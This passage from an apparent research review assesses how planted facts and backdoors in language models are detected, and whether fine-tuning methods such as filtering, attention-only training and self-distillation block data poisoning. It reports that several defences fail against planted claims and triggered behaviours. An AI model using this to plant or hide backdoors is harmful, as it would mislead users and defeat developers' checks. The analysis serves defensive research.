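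Detection rates are much higher when someone plants a fact by editing the weights directly, as a publisher could. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) reports that simple classifiers reliably detected such edits in two models. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the planted answer from the changed weights with up to 99% accuracy and reversed up to 94% of the edits. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) built a single mask over the edited weights that reversed more than 70% of edits it had not been fitted to. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the original answer for about 80% of edited facts by changing only the model's input.

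These results suggest that direct edits often suppress the old fact without erasing it. The results may not apply to claims planted through training text. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, direct editing produced much shallower changes than synthetic documents did, so these high rates come from a less effective way of planting claims.

### Preventing the model from learning the poison

The measures that reduce hallucinations were designed for ordinary new facts, so most of what follows about using them against poisoning is inference. Early stopping should help mainly against a claim that appears only a few times per epoch. It would do little against SilentCall, which took two epochs, or against the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted in one epoch.

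Filtering out examples whose answers the model does not already give looks more promising against claims. Before fine-tuning, a model that has learned the usual baking temperature would seldom or never answer 450°F, so the filter would delete that example. But it would also delete true new facts, which defeats the purpose of fine-tuning if the developer wants to add them. Kaplan and colleagues queried the model 20 times per question to sort their facts. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take two million queries. The filter also needs short questions with definite answers, so it would not work on ordinary documents without some way of extracting the claims. And it may let planted behaviours through, because a poisoned example that correctly answers an English question in German would pass a check on the facts.

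In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, attention-only training blocked nearly all new facts, so it should also stop many false claims that come as questions and answers. It probably does much less to stop planted behaviours. When the researchers trained a model on Alpaca this way, the share of its responses that a judge preferred in a standard comparison rose from 38.8% to 47.2%, most of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised it to 50.5%. If a model can learn to follow instructions through attention-only training, it can probably also learn to switch into German when a phrase appears. A behaviour that depends on new information, such as the exact address for stolen credentials, might be harder to learn.

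Two experiments come closer to testing such limits on poison, and neither is encouraging. Khilar's models learned the backdoor at full strength even when their first six layers were frozen during training. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims using low-rank adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. After one epoch the claims were much weaker than with the usual rank of 64, but after ten epochs they were strong.

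Self-distillation has a different weakness. It lets the model learn new facts while keeping its other answers close to those of a saved copy. It would therefore probably let in a false claim about an unfamiliar subject and suppress the forgetting that might have raised suspicion. Slocum and colleagues tested a similar penalty on a small Qwen model, applying it only to the ordinary web text in the training mix. When the penalty was very strong, the model mentioned the planted claim less often, and the planting worked almost as well.

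Contested claims and triggered behaviours might be harder to plant, because the saved copy would give the usual baking temperature, or a normal reply to the trigger, and the penalty would pull the model back towards that answer. The benefit would depend on the strength of the penalty. If the developer saves the copy after training on poisoned examples, self-distillation could instead help to preserve the poison.
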